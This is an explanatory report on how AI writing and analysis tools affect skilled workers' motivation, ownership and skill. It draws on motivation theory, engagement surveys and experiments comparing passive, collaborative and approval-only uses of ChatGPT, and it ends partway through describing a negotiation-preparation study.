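# Designing AI tools that assist skilled workers without undermining their motivation

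## What keeps skilled workers engaged, and what an AI tool can change

AI tools now draft text, write code, recommend treatments and sort job applicants for people who trained for years to do this work themselves. Employers mostly introduce these tools to save time or raise quality. The tools also change the job by taking over some tasks and adding others, mainly instructing the system and checking its output. Psychologists have studied for half a century which features of a job make people want to do it well, and their theories can help predict when an AI tool will make a skilled worker's job better and when it will make it worse.

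An AI tool can raise workers' output while lowering their motivation. Suppose a tool writes a tax adviser's opinions in full, and the adviser spends the day reading and approving them. The adviser handles twice as many cases right away, but any losses come later and are harder to measure. The adviser may lose focus and approve a wrong opinion, which is a case of overreliance (accepting AI output that the worker should have questioned). After a year without writing opinions, the adviser may also be worse at judging them, which is deskilling (losing a skill through disuse). Or the adviser may leave. An employer who counts only cases per day will miss these losses. They could be large or close to nothing, and some work is so dull that workers don't mind giving it up.

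### Augmentation and automation

Augmentation means using AI to support a task while the worker keeps primary responsibility and makes the decisions. Automation means using AI to perform a whole task with little or no human involvement. For example, a program that flags doubtful clauses in a contract augments a lawyer's reading of it, while a program that translates product descriptions and publishes them without human review automates translation.

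The line between augmenting and automating work was easier to draw when a tool finished a sentence or suggested a diagnosis. AI agents, which are programs that carry out many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one, now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A tool can automate a task within a job that it augments. When a developer describes a feature in the morning and reviews the finished code in the afternoon, the agent has automated the coding, but it still augments the developer in the sense that the developer answers for the result and can reject it.

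The label, then, matters less for motivation than which decisions the person still makes and whether they are real decisions. Workers also have some say in this, since they can often use the same tool passively (letting the AI produce the work and approving or copying the result) or collaboratively (developing their own ideas with the AI and contributing substance). *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of earlier research, reports that AI use can raise engagement, but that workers become more alienated and less engaged when AI takes over the central decisions or the creative parts of their work.

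### Two theories of what makes work motivating

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan based self-determination theory on three psychological needs. Autonomy is deciding what to do and how to do it, and feeling that you do. Competence is feeling effective and feeling that you are getting better at something. Relatedness is feeling connected to other people. The theory predicts that people bring their own motivation to work that meets these needs, and that employers have to apply pressure when work frustrates those needs.

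Intrinsic motivation means doing a task because it is interesting or satisfying, while extrinsic motivation means doing it to achieve something else. Deci, Olafsen and Ryan (2017), in *Self-Determination Theory in Work Organizations*, draw a more important distinction, between autonomous and controlled motivation. Autonomous motivation includes intrinsic motivation and extrinsic motivation that a person has fully internalised. For example, a nurse may find record-keeping tedious but still do it carefully because accurate records protect patients. Controlled motivation comes from outside pressure, such as a bonus or a watchful supervisor, or from inner pressure, such as guilt. So a tool can make a job less enjoyable without destroying the worker's motivation, provided the worker still believes in the purpose of the remaining work.

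The evidence for self-determination theory in the workplace is broad but mostly correlational. *Understanding and shaping the future of work with self-determination theory* (Gagné, Parker and colleagues, 2022) cites meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results) in which workers whose needs were better satisfied performed better, suffered less burnout, felt more committed to their organisation and had weaker intentions to quit. *Intrinsic Need Satisfaction* (Baard, Deci and Ryan, 2004) found that employees in two work organisations who saw their managers as supporting their autonomy reported more satisfaction of the three needs. That satisfaction in turn predicted their performance evaluations and psychological adjustment. These correlations cannot rule out the possibility that managers also give good performers more freedom.

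Zhang and colleagues describe a meta-analysis in which intrinsic motivation, or enjoyment of the work itself, was the strongest predictor of well-being and engagement, whereas performance depended most on identified regulation, which means doing a task because one accepts its value. The nurse's conscientious record-keeping is an example of identified regulation. Making a job less interesting may therefore reduce a worker's output less than their satisfaction, at least while they still believe in the work.

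Self-determination theory concerns the person. The job characteristics model, which the organisational psychologists J. Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham published in the mid-1970s, concerns the job, and so lends itself more readily to design. It has five ingredients:

- Variety: how many different skills the job uses.
- Identity: how far the worker completes a whole, recognisable piece of work.
- Significance: how much the work matters to other people.
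- Autonomy: how much freedom the worker has over method and schedule.
- Feedback: how clearly the work itself reveals whether it went well.

Hackman and Oldham reasoned that variety, identity and significance all make work feel meaningful, and that a job strong in one can make up for weakness in another. They therefore averaged these ratings. Autonomy produces a feeling of responsibility and feedback produces knowledge of results, and since they thought motivation needed both of these as well as meaning, they multiplied:

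**Motivating potential = (variety + identity + significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback**

With ratings from 1 to 7, the result ranges from 1 to 343. The following example uses invented ratings to compare the job of an analyst who researches and writes briefings for a health ministry with the same analyst's job after a tool starts producing the drafts and the analyst only approves them.

| | Writing the briefings | Approving drafts |
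|---|---|---|
| Variety | 6 | 3 |
| Identity | 5 | 3 |
| Significance | 7 | 7 |
| Autonomy | 6 | 3 |
| Feedback | 5 | 5 |
| Motivating potential | 180 | 65 |
| Simple sum of the ratings | 29 | 21 |

Before the tool arrives, the first three ratings average 6, and 6 × 6 × 5 gives a score of 180. Afterwards they average 4.33, and 4.33 × 3 × 5 gives 65. The briefings matter to patients as much as before, but that does little to keep the score up. Most of the drop comes from autonomy, which falls from 6 to 3. If the analyst had kept autonomy at 6 by choosing the question, the sources and the line of argument while the tool did the drafting, the score would have been 130.

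Later tests have given little support to multiplying the ratings. Yitzhak Fried and Gerald Ferris reviewed nearly 200 studies of the model in 1987 and found that a plain sum of the five ratings predicted outcomes at least as well as the formula did. One likely reason is that each rating contains some error, and multiplying ratings compounds the errors. For the analyst, the formula gives a loss of 64% and the simple sum gives 28%, because the sum gives a point of autonomy no more weight than a point of variety. It seems safest to treat the five characteristics as a checklist with decent support and the exact score as a rough guide. However, few ordinary jobs have almost no autonomy, so studies of them provide little evidence about that extreme, where the two calculations differ most. A job that consists only of approving work might fall there.

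The formula also leaves out contact with other people. If a junior analyst stops asking a senior colleague for advice because a chatbot answers faster, the five ratings may not change, even though both analysts have lost some of what Deci and Ryan call relatedness. Later models of work design, such as SMART, add social contact and a tolerable workload.

### How researchers measure motivation

Most studies measure engagement with questionnaires, which may ask respondents to rate their agreement with statements about their interest and enjoyment in a task they have just completed, or about their job as a whole. Researchers commonly divide work engagement into vigour, dedication and absorption. Questionnaires are cheap and can measure feelings that nobody can observe, but the answers depend on respondents' mood, what they did just before, and what they think their employer would like to hear.

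Other researchers measure behaviour. In Deci's early experiments, the experimenter left participants alone with a puzzle and some magazines and timed how long they kept working on the puzzle when they didn't have to. Workplace studies use hours, the number of revisions or the length of a text. These measures avoid the problem of flattering answers, but they are harder to interpret when an AI tool is supposed to reduce time and effort. An illustrator who spends half as long on a picture may have lost interest or just finished sooner. A worker may also put in long hours out of fear of dismissal. Time and effort do not always change together, either. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), from the American polling company Gallup, reports that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing since they began using AI, while most notice no change in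 mental effort.

Quitting is the most expensive sign of low motivation and the one employers care about most. But it is slow to appear, and it also depends on things unrelated to the task, such as savings, family and the supply of other jobs. Many studies instead measure whether people say they intend to leave, which has the same weaknesses as other questionnaire measures.

A worker can report boredom, work as hard as ever and stay for twenty years. Measures of boredom, effort and retention can disagree without any of them being faulty, because how a worker feels, how hard they work and whether they stay are different things.

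Workers can like an AI tool and still dislike what it does to their job. A lawyer may be delighted by how fast a drafting program fills a page but find the resulting day of checking tedious. A doctor may dislike a clumsy program even though it frees an hour for patients. A survey question about satisfaction with the tool would not measure these changes to the job, which depend largely on whether AI takes over the tedious tasks or the interesting ones first. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, 65% of employees in organisations that had implemented AI said in May 2026 that it had a positive effect on their productivity and efficiency, but this does not show whether they looked forward to their work.

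### How many people work for more than pay

Most workers surveyed by Jacobs (2026) for *What is Work For?* had a main motive other than pay, so a duller job at the same salary could trouble many of them. The survey, which Google DeepMind supported, covered 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, and Jacobs sorted the workers among them by main motive. Pay and benefits came first for 26%, while one third were intrinsically motivated, 23% valued the social side of work most, and 17% valued recognition and prestige. These shares varied little with income or between white-collar and blue-collar jobs. Jacobs defines intrinsic motivation more broadly than usual, including people who value a sense of purpose or of contributing to society as well as those who like the work itself.

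Jacobs also asked what guaranteed income would persuade people to give up their jobs. A majority would have left for their current salary, but one fifth would have refused even 120% of it, as would nearly a quarter of intrinsically motivated workers. Intrinsically motivated workers asked for only modestly more than pay-motivated ones, with a median of 80% of salary compared with 70%. Once Jacobs adjusted for occupation, income and country, the average gap shrank to about two percentage points, or five to six after allowing for those who refused every offer. Although the offer was hypothetical, the answers suggest that non-monetary motives are common but, for most people, worth less than a full salary.

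Gallup's engagement figures are closer to a measure of how well an organisation treats its people than to a measure of intrinsic motivation. Gallup asks employees to rate twelve statements, then uses a proprietary formula to classify the employees. Some statements concern the content of the work, such as having the chance to do what one does best every day. Gallup's *Employee Engagement* reports that 33% of US employees agreed with that statement in August 2026. Other statements concern equipment, praise, or having a best friend at work.

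By that measure, 29% of US employees were engaged in August 2026 and 18% were actively disengaged. Harter (2026), in *U.S. Employee Engagement Below 30% for First Time in 15 Years*, links the drop to less clarity about expectations and a weaker feeling that someone at work cares. The timing doesn't fit well with AI as the cause, although 32% of employees now use it at work at least a few times a week. According to Gallup's *Employee Engagement Remains Flat as AI Adoption Accelerates*, engagement peaked at 36% in 2020, before generative AI reached most offices, and had fallen to 31% by 2024. It then stayed there through the first half of 2026 while AI use grew.

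If anything, comparisons between workers suggest the opposite. In the first half of 2026, within organisations that had adopted AI, employees who used it at least weekly were eight points more engaged than those who used it less. Employees whose managers actively supported AI use had an engagement rate of 48%, against 30% for the rest. The eight-point gap does not establish that AI use raises engagement. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that AI users are more likely to hold good jobs already, and people in good jobs are more engaged whether or not they use AI. Gallup considers AI use the likelier cause because all these employees work in adopting organisations, but that does not rule out differences in their jobs. The gap between adopting and non-adopting organisations is also unstable. Among hybrid employees, it shrank from eight points to two in one quarter,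 according to *U.S. employee engagement falls to 29%, lowest since 2011, Gallup finds* (2026), a news report on the August survey.

Surveys that follow the same people over time give somewhat stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 360 employees in three waves and found that those who used AI more went on to report better moods at work. More meaningful work and higher engagement statistically accounted for the whole link, which was stronger among people who rated their collaboration with the AI highly. But the employees chose how much to use AI, and enthusiastic workers may both adopt new tools early and feel better about their jobs. Researchers have to assign a tool at random to separate its effect from the traits of the people who choose to use it.

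## Office writing: motivation after the AI is taken away

In four online experiments published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues assigned some of the 3,562 participants to do an office task with ChatGPT and others to do it alone. In most of the comparisons, everyone then did a different task without AI. ChatGPT improved the work people did with it, but when they moved on to work without it, they became less interested in what they were doing and more bored.

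### The drop on the next task

In a study reported by Braun in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (2025), participants wrote Facebook posts, drafted emails and reviewed a subordinate's performance, tasks that many office workers do every week. Each person did two tasks in a row and, after each one, rated how much control they had felt, how motivated they were and how bored they were.

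*Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring?* (Gülen, 2025) describes experiments that compared people who worked alone on two tasks with people who used AI on the first and worked alone on the second. The last experiment added a group that worked alone first and then with AI, and a group that used AI on both tasks.

Participants wrote longer, more analytical performance reviews and warmer emails with ChatGPT. A longer review isn't necessarily fairer, so these measures reflect polish more than usefulness. People who had used ChatGPT on the first task did no better alone on the second than people who had never had it, and in some cases did slightly worse. This is not very surprising, since the second task was different and ChatGPT had done much of the first.

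The 11% fall in intrinsic motivation and 20% rise in boredom that news reports repeated are the average changes, across the studies, when people used AI on one task and then did another without it. The researchers explain this in an article for managers, which the American Association for Physician Leadership reprinted as *Research*. Ratings stayed roughly steady among people who worked without AI both times. The 11% figure therefore does not mean that writing with ChatGPT was 11% less motivating than writing without it.

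Suppose someone who has just written an email with ChatGPT rates their interest at 5.0 out of 7 and their boredom at 2.5. If their ratings changed by the average amounts, they would be about 4.5 and 3.0 on the next task. Both would change by about half a point, and the percentage change is larger for boredom only because boredom started lower.

Participants' sense of control changed in the opposite direction. It was lower while they worked with AI and recovered when they worked alone. Self-determination theory would predict that people who regain control enjoy their work more, but these participants enjoyed it less. The reprinted article suggests that AI takes over the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the stimulating ones, and that going back to solo work feels dull by contrast.

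The ratings alone don't show whether ChatGPT made the unaided task worse than it would otherwise have been or made the assisted task unusually pleasant, in which case people were only returning to normal. Employers should worry much more about the first possibility. To tell the two apart, researchers have to compare people who have just lost the AI with people who never had it.

### Copying and collaborating

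Yidan Yin of Penn State and three co-authors made that comparison in a smaller study, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026. They recruited about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. According to Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*, the researchers matched the writing tasks to each person's occupation and assigned each person to write manually, work on their own ideas with AI (collaborative use), or copy and paste what the AI produced (passive use). Everyone then did a second writing task manually. The session took 20 to 30 minutes.

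After the first task, passive users reported nearly 20% less psychological ownership of the text than manual writers. They also reported nearly 10% less confidence in doing the task without AI (self-efficacy) and found the work nearly 10% less meaningful. Collaborative users gave about the same ratings as manual writers.

Passive users nevertheless enjoyed the first task more than manual writers did and were more satisfied with the result, with gains of up to 29%. When they returned to manual writing, they reported a large drop in both. Their satisfaction fell to 21% below that of people who had written manually both times, and their self-efficacy and sense of meaning remained lower. Satisfaction fell less among people who had used the AI collaboratively. An employer who surveyed staff right after introducing the tool would probably have concluded that copying and pasting was the best way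 to use it.

Yin's explanation is that people enjoy getting a good result for little effort and then become reluctant to make the effort themselves. Watching AI do their job well also leaves them feeling unneeded. Collaborative users had put their own ideas into the first text, so writing without AI was less of a change for them.

The study may have been too small to detect a modest harm from collaborative use. If the researchers divided participants evenly, each group had about 90 people, and a study of that size will often miss a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. The passive users were also told to copy, which may itself reduce a person's sense of autonomy. Someone who chooses to paste in a routine reply might not mind.

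Other studies have broadly similar findings. *Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster, compared AI-assisted and manual work among 408 people and found less meaning and ownership with AI, though people who were satisfied with their jobs were less affected. In a Middlesex University survey of AI use among 1,923 people in Canada and the United States, those who challenged the chatbot's output or added their own research felt more confident and more like authors, according to The Star (*Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality*, 2026). The survey shows only a correlation, and confident people may be more willing to challenge a chatbot.

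### When people think AI has already done the creative part

If people lose motivation because they feel unneeded, they might lose some just from believing that AI did the interesting part, even if they never used it themselves. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, tested this with nationally representative samples of 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. They preregistered their plan before collecting the data. Participants read that many people drink too little water, then judged the same three slogans for a public health campaign. The researchers told some participants that a marketing professional had written the slogans and others that AI-powered marketing software had.

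Participants rated how meaningful they found the task, from 1 to 7, before and after judging the slogans. To measure effort, the researchers invited everyone at the end to suggest a slogan and counted the genuine attempts. This measure relies on behavior rather than self-report, although suggesting a slogan took only a moment.

The effect on meaning was tiny. Ratings fell in both groups between the two questions, by about 0.09 points more among people who thought AI had written the slogans. The difference was statistically significant only when the researchers combined the data from the two countries.

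The effect on effort was larger. About 26% of participants offered a slogan, and attributing the slogans to AI lowered that share by 3.4 percentage points, or 13% of the average. *When people think AI did the creative work*, the researchers' summary for the American think tank Brookings, describes the effects as similar in both countries, but the working paper's figures for effort are quite different. The share fell by more than four points in the Netherlands and by less than one in the United States, where the change could easily be due to chance. The gap between the countries could also be due to chance. The evidence seems to support a modest average effect, but it doesn't yet show how widely that effect holds.

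An earlier experiment by Abel and Johnson, which Nikolova and colleagues discuss, had the opposite result. Participants could transcribe text to read the end of a short story, and those who thought ChatGPT had written the story transcribed about 19% more words. However, only people who had chosen to continue transcribed anything, and copying text to read an ending is very different from volunteering an idea. Neither experiment involved people's actual jobs, and only about half of the American and Dutch participants were working.

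### Ownership as the mechanism

Psychologists say people come to feel that something is theirs by controlling it, putting something of themselves into it and knowing it closely. Writing a text involves all three, while pasting one in involves very little of any. *Delegated Minds* (2026) reports an experiment in which 138 people wrote either manually or with a GPT-based assistant. Those with the assistant felt they had less control over the text, had put less of themselves into it and knew it less well.

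*Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) examined whether ownership of a goal affects what people do later. In the study, 470 American adults wrote a reflection on the past year. Some then wrote three personal goals, while others retyped, word for word, three goals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had drafted from their reflection. The AI's goals were more specific and easier to measure. But the people given them rated their ownership at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.2 among people who wrote their own, and felt less committed.

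Two weeks later, 332 participants returned. Of those who had written their own goals, 73% said they had acted on at least two of them, compared with 47% of those with AI-written goals. This gap of 26 percentage points is much larger than any in the slogan experiment.

Ownership statistically accounted for 32% of the effect on action, though the margin of error extended almost down to zero, so most of the gap must have another explanation. People may have ignored the AI's goals because the goals fitted their lives badly, or because they had forgotten them, since they also remembered them less accurately. Unlike an email, which serves its purpose once it is sent, a personal goal is useless unless somebody acts on it for weeks. The result is therefore most relevant to documents that their authors have to carry out, such as a project plan or a sales strategy, and has little bearing on routine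 correspondence.

### What the short experiments leave open

Wu and Yin measured feelings within minutes, in online exercises with no consequences outside the study. A manager reviewing a real subordinate knows the review may affect that person's pay. Accepting a task's purpose can keep people working well when it bores them, as with the nurse who keeps careful records. But an office worker may switch between AI and solo work several times a day for years, and the effect of each switch could build up or wear off.

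Early reactions can wear off. Nikolova and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang in which access to ChatGPT raised job satisfaction among professionals doing writing tasks, but the increase had disappeared after two weeks. In a longer study, Kares and colleagues followed 18 psychology graduate students for 13 weeks and found that they felt less control and responsibility when they used ChatGPT. That sample is too small to support conclusions about office workers.

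Some evidence also comes from behaviour. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), some participants had GPT-5 for a series of fraction problems or reading questions, then lost it without warning for the last three. Others worked without AI throughout. Anyone could skip a question without penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up. The table shows the results for the last three questions.

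| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, without earlier AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, without earlier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, original | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeat | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The original fractions experiment probably exaggerates the gap. The researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, a test that weak participants could pass only with AI. To avoid this, the repeat experiment used an unaided test at the start. Participants still gave fewer correct answers after using AI, but the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

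How people had used the AI seems to matter here too. In the repeat, those who had mainly asked for answers later skipped 13% of the problems, compared with 5% for those who had asked for hints or explanations. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two further problem-solving studies, where people who kept thinking for themselves while using AI did better alone afterwards. People chose how to use the AI in all these comparisons, so the more determined ones may have both asked for hints and persisted later.

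Liu and colleagues suggest that when AI finishes a task in seconds, people begin to expect that speed, so the same work feels slower and harder without help. This could also explain the boredom in Wu's experiments. Such a contrast effect need not be specific to AI. A human ghostwriter or a good template might make the next task just as dull. Researchers could test this by giving some participants a first text written by a colleague. If those participants were as bored on the next task as those who had used AI, the cause would be the sudden loss of help.

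A contrast effect would still be a problem for someone who has to switch between assisted and unaided work all day. The important question is how long the effect lasts, but Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI. Contrast with easy work also cannot explain everything that Wu and colleagues found. Gülen reports that people who moved from solo work to AI lost motivation as well, which suggests that giving up the interesting part of a task is itself demotivating.

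Some employers will never take the AI away. A manager who writes every future email with it won't face the dullness of writing one unaided, and low confidence in doing so matters less. But most work still happens without AI. Nikolova and colleagues cite survey estimates that 43% of US workers used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026, yet it accounted for only 5.2% of total working hours. For now, even regular users often have to go back to working without it.

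Permanent access also doesn't prevent losses that occur during assisted work. Yin's passive users felt less ownership and found less meaning while they still had the AI. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) reports average intrinsic motivation ratings of 4.08 for AI-assisted creative work and 4.93 for work that people did alone. That seems to conflict with the pleasure Yin's participants took in copying and pasting. People may care more about their own creative work than about a writing exercise on Prolific, where they welcome a shortcut.

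AI use does not have to make office workers unhappy. Zhang and colleagues describe studies in which employees found their work more satisfying and meaningful when they worked directly with AI as a teammate, took part in the decisions and remained accountable for the outcome.

### Should workers rotate between assisted and unaided tasks?

Wu and colleagues advise managers to alternate AI-assisted and independent tasks, preferably starting the day with demanding solo work and leaving AI-supported tasks for later. Their experiments did not test this advice, since each participant did only two short tasks.

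The results count somewhat against a rotating schedule, because motivation fell when people went from AI to solo work, and rotating adds more of those switches. If people start the day working alone and use AI later, they don't switch back to solo work until the next morning, and the effect may well be gone by then. But they also switch from solo work to AI, and in Wu's last experiment that change lowered both motivation and the sense of control.

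Rotation makes more sense as a way to protect skill. A manager who writes some reviews alone stays in practice and is better able to notice when the AI has written a bad one. That benefit could justify some boredom, but rotation may not make the work more interesting.

Changing how people use AI within a task looks more promising, although researchers disagree about whether the person or the AI should start. In an article for managers, Wu and colleagues suggest that AI could outline a performance review and the manager could then add personal observations. Chi and colleagues recommend that the person write the first draft and the AI suggest revisions, because people come to feel ownership of a text by working out what they want to say. Neither team compared the two orders, though *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* describes an experiment that assigned writers different shares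 of the work.

Starting with the person's own draft seems safer for texts that the writer cares about or will have to act on. It is closer to what Yin's collaborative users did, and they showed little sign of the losses that came with copying. It also saves less time, so employers need to decide when to use it. It is probably worth the extra minutes for a performance review, but it isn't for an email to book a meeting room.

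## Story writing: three ways to divide the work with AI

Office workers who pasted in ChatGPT's text lost more than those who developed their own ideas with it, but the experiments did not separate the stages of writing. A writer could plan the story and leave the prose to AI, or share every stage with it. Kartik Hosanagar and Daehwan Ahn compared three such divisions in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (*PNAS Nexus*, November 2026). Writers took about the same time with each design. When they could only approve or reject what ChatGPT produced, their stories were duller and they were less satisfied with the process.

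### Who did what at each stage

The participants were 285 students in an elective course on emerging technologies, who earned bonus credit for taking part. On the first day, each wrote a 1,000-word story without AI. On the second day, after some training in prompting, each wrote another with ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. Hosanagar and Ahn randomly assigned each student to one of three designs for the second story.

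| Stage | Human Confirmation | Human Creativity | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | ChatGPT lists ideas; the student picks one or asks for more | The student works alone | Either starts and both contribute |
| Outline | ChatGPT writes it; the student approves it or asks for another | The student works alone | Either starts and both contribute |
| Draft | ChatGPT writes it; the student approves it or asks for another | ChatGPT writes it from the student's outline; the student approves it or asks for another | Either writes and the student can revise |
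| Edit | ChatGPT edits until the student is satisfied | ChatGPT edits until the student is satisfied | Both edit |

Students in the Human Confirmation group could not put any of their own ideas into their prompts. If they disliked a plot, they could ask for a different one but could not suggest it. The same rule applied to students in the Human Creativity group once drafting began. Students in the Copilot group could do as much or as little of each stage as they liked.

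In practice, the groups differed mainly in who planned the story. In essays the students wrote afterwards, 80% of the Human Confirmation group mentioned that the AI had come up with the idea, while 78% of the Human Creativity group said they had come up with it themselves. All three groups used ChatGPT for drafting in much the same way.

### Time and quality

Students reported spending 36% less time on the second story than on the first, and 69% less on drafting, although they spent longer on editing. ChatGPT probably explains much of the time saved, but it is unclear how much, because everyone wrote the unaided story first. Practice may have made the second story quicker, and some students may have been tired of the exercise by then.

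The comparison between designs does not have this problem, because all three groups wrote in the same order. Hosanagar and Ahn found no significant difference in completion time between the designs. According to estimates in the 2024 preprint of *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Copilot saved about three minutes less than Human Confirmation, with a margin of error of roughly ten minutes. A modest difference is therefore possible, but there is no sign that contributing more took students much longer.

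Quality did depend on the design. Two fellow students and two paid assistants scored each story from 1 to 7 without knowing how its author had worked. Hosanagar and Ahn then compared how much each group's scores had changed since the unaided story, a method called difference-in-differences. Overall quality under Human Confirmation fell by 0.43 points relative to Copilot (P = 0.007). It also fell by 0.27 points relative to Human Creativity, but that difference could be due to chance (P = 0.079).

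Despite those two results, the group averages in the preprint suggest that Copilot does not produce better stories than Human Creativity. Copilot writers rose from 4.77 to 5.03 and Human Creativity writers from 4.90 to 5.05, so the two groups finished almost level. Copilot writers improved more partly because they happened to start lower. Human Confirmation writers fell from 4.92 to 4.77.

The approved stories were mainly less interesting and less coherent. Their ratings for interest fell from 4.96 to 4.72, below what the same students had achieved without AI. Originality ratings hardly differed between designs.

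### Satisfaction, pride and partnership

After the second story, students in the Human Creativity and Copilot groups rated their satisfaction with the writing process about 0.6 to 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale than students in the Human Confirmation group did. They were also about 20 percentage points more likely to say they would use the same process again. Human Confirmation students thought ChatGPT had contributed more to their stories, but they rated its help lower.

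Students in the Human Confirmation group also felt less flexibility. When asked whether the process had let them achieve what they wanted, they gave an average of 5.10 for the story they wrote unaided and 4.31 for the AI story they approved. The other groups had no comparable drop. The Human Confirmation group's overall satisfaction was about the same as without AI, while the other groups reported an improvement.

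The evidence on satisfaction is weaker than the evidence on quality. Satisfaction ratings differed clearly between the groups on the second day, but when Hosanagar and Ahn compared changes in each person's ratings, the differences between designs could have been due to chance. Measuring change combines two imprecise ratings, which adds noise, and some students did not complete the surveys. Because students were randomly assigned, the second-day comparison is reasonable evidence by itself, though it would be more convincing if both comparisons had shown a clear difference.

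The essays are consistent with this result. A language model coded 270 of them for ten themes, and a person independently coded a fifth of those. Human Confirmation students expressed less pride in their stories and a weaker sense of partnership with the AI than the other two groups combined. When researchers test ten themes, one may well differ by chance. After a correction for this, the difference in partnership is still statistically significant, but the difference in pride falls just short. One student felt "super removed from the content of the story". However, explicit complaints about losing authorship or a personal voice did not differ as clearly between groups.

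Unlike passive users in the office experiment, these students did not enjoy the shortcut, perhaps partly because they cared more about creative work. They were also using GPT-3.5, which was poor at writing stories, and they complained of flat, generic plots that drifted from what they had in mind. A current model would remove some of that frustration. Hosanagar and Ahn expect the satisfaction gap to persist even with better models, because people want to exercise judgement and feel that they have created something. That is plausible, but their experiment cannot show how much of the dissatisfaction came from having no say and how much came from the poor stories.

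None of these questions measured intrinsic motivation directly. Students rated a process they had used once, for course credit, and nobody observed whether they went on writing stories when they didn't have to.

### Similar stories and frustrated experts

Handing over the planning also made the stories more alike. Hosanagar and Ahn used an OpenAI model to turn each story into a list of numbers representing its content, then compared that list with the average for the other stories in its group. On this measure, where 1 is a perfect match, similarity was 0.78 under Human Confirmation, 0.74 under Copilot, 0.71 under Human Creativity and 0.65 for the unaided stories.

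The approved stories mixed 4.1 genres on average, compared with 3.5 for the unaided ones. Young adult fiction became less common, and fantasy, crime and science fiction more common. But ChatGPT nudged everyone in similar directions. A student who would otherwise have written about school might welcome the change, though a magazine editor choosing from a hundred such stories would have less variety than before. Readers who judge one story at a time may not notice the similarity, which could explain why the originality scores held up.

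Human Confirmation seems to have suited the strongest writers least. In the preprint, a student who had outscored a classmate by one point without AI could expect to stay about 0.2 points ahead under Human Creativity or Copilot, but less than 0.1 ahead under Human Confirmation. Strong writers did worse when they could only approve, and weak writers did no better. Results were similar for a test of verbal creativity, in which people name ten nouns as unrelated as possible. Average and high scorers wrote better stories when they helped with the planning.

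This makes sense, because someone with good ideas has more to lose from a ban on using them. But the estimates of how much of their lead students kept are so imprecise that the difference between designs could be due to chance. The weakest writers' large gains over their first stories are even harder to interpret, since people who score badly once tend to score better the next time anyway. The balance between writers and AI may also have shifted since GPT-3.5, which averaged 85.7 on the same noun test, against 82.3 for the students, so it already beat the typical participant but not the best.

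Hosanagar and Ahn describe Human Confirmation as a cautionary case but add that it may suit routine work that nobody finds satisfying. In a real job, a writer who disliked the plot would tell the AI what to change. The experiment shows what happens when a workflow prevents this, as some employers' approval queues do.

### How a little control makes people accept an algorithm

The idea that people accept a machine's output more readily if they can alter it comes from older research on forecasting. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how well American high school students had done on a maths test. Participants could use a statistical model, but first learned that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They earned a bigger bonus for more accurate forecasts.

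In a laboratory experiment with 288 people, only 32% chose the model when they had to accept all its forecasts unchanged. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. When they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts, 73% chose it. People who could make these changes also made smaller errors, because more of them used the model.

A second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how much freedom people needed to adjust the model's forecasts. When the forecasts were fixed, 47% chose to use the model. That rose to 71% when people could adjust the forecasts by 10 or 5 percentiles, and to 68% when they could adjust them by only 2. The model is usually off by 17.5 percentiles, so an adjustment of 2 can correct almost none of its error. People seem to have wanted some control without caring much about the amount.

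In a third experiment, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process than people who had to use them unchanged, and about equally satisfied whether or not their adjustments were limited. Limits improved accuracy, since people often made the forecasts worse. In a later round, those who chose limited adjustment were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 20.3 for those who chose to adjust freely and 24.5 for those who relied on their own judgement.

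This is useful advice for an employer with a good but imperfect model, because letting staff make small corrections reduces accuracy only slightly and may persuade many more of them to use the model. But Dietvorst and colleagues studied acceptance and satisfaction among students and online workers, and they note that professional forecasters might respond differently. They did not ask whether participants found the forecasting interesting or felt the forecasts were their own. A designer could therefore increase adoption by adding a slider that barely changes a tool's output, without making the job any less dull.

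### Control without ownership

A more recent experiment measured control and ownership separately. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026) asked 800 adults recruited through Prolific to prepare for a difficult negotiation. Each represented a fictional aid organisation that wanted to bring food into a refugee camp. A militia commander controlled access to the camp and demanded rations for the militia's members. Few participants negotiated for a living, and almost half had no negotiation experience.

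Everyone had 15 minutes to study 15 documents, about 7,000 words in total, using one of four interfaces:

- Reader had the documents and a notepad, with no AI.
- Chatbot added an AI assistant that could draw on all the documents.
- AI-Prefilled added both the assistant and a finished analysis. The AI had arranged it under headings adapted from a manual for humanitarian negotiators, such as what each side wanted, where they agreed and which deals might work.
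- Co-Evolving had the assistant and the same headings, but they started empty. The AI filled them in from the participant's conversation with it, and the participant could accept or reject later changes.

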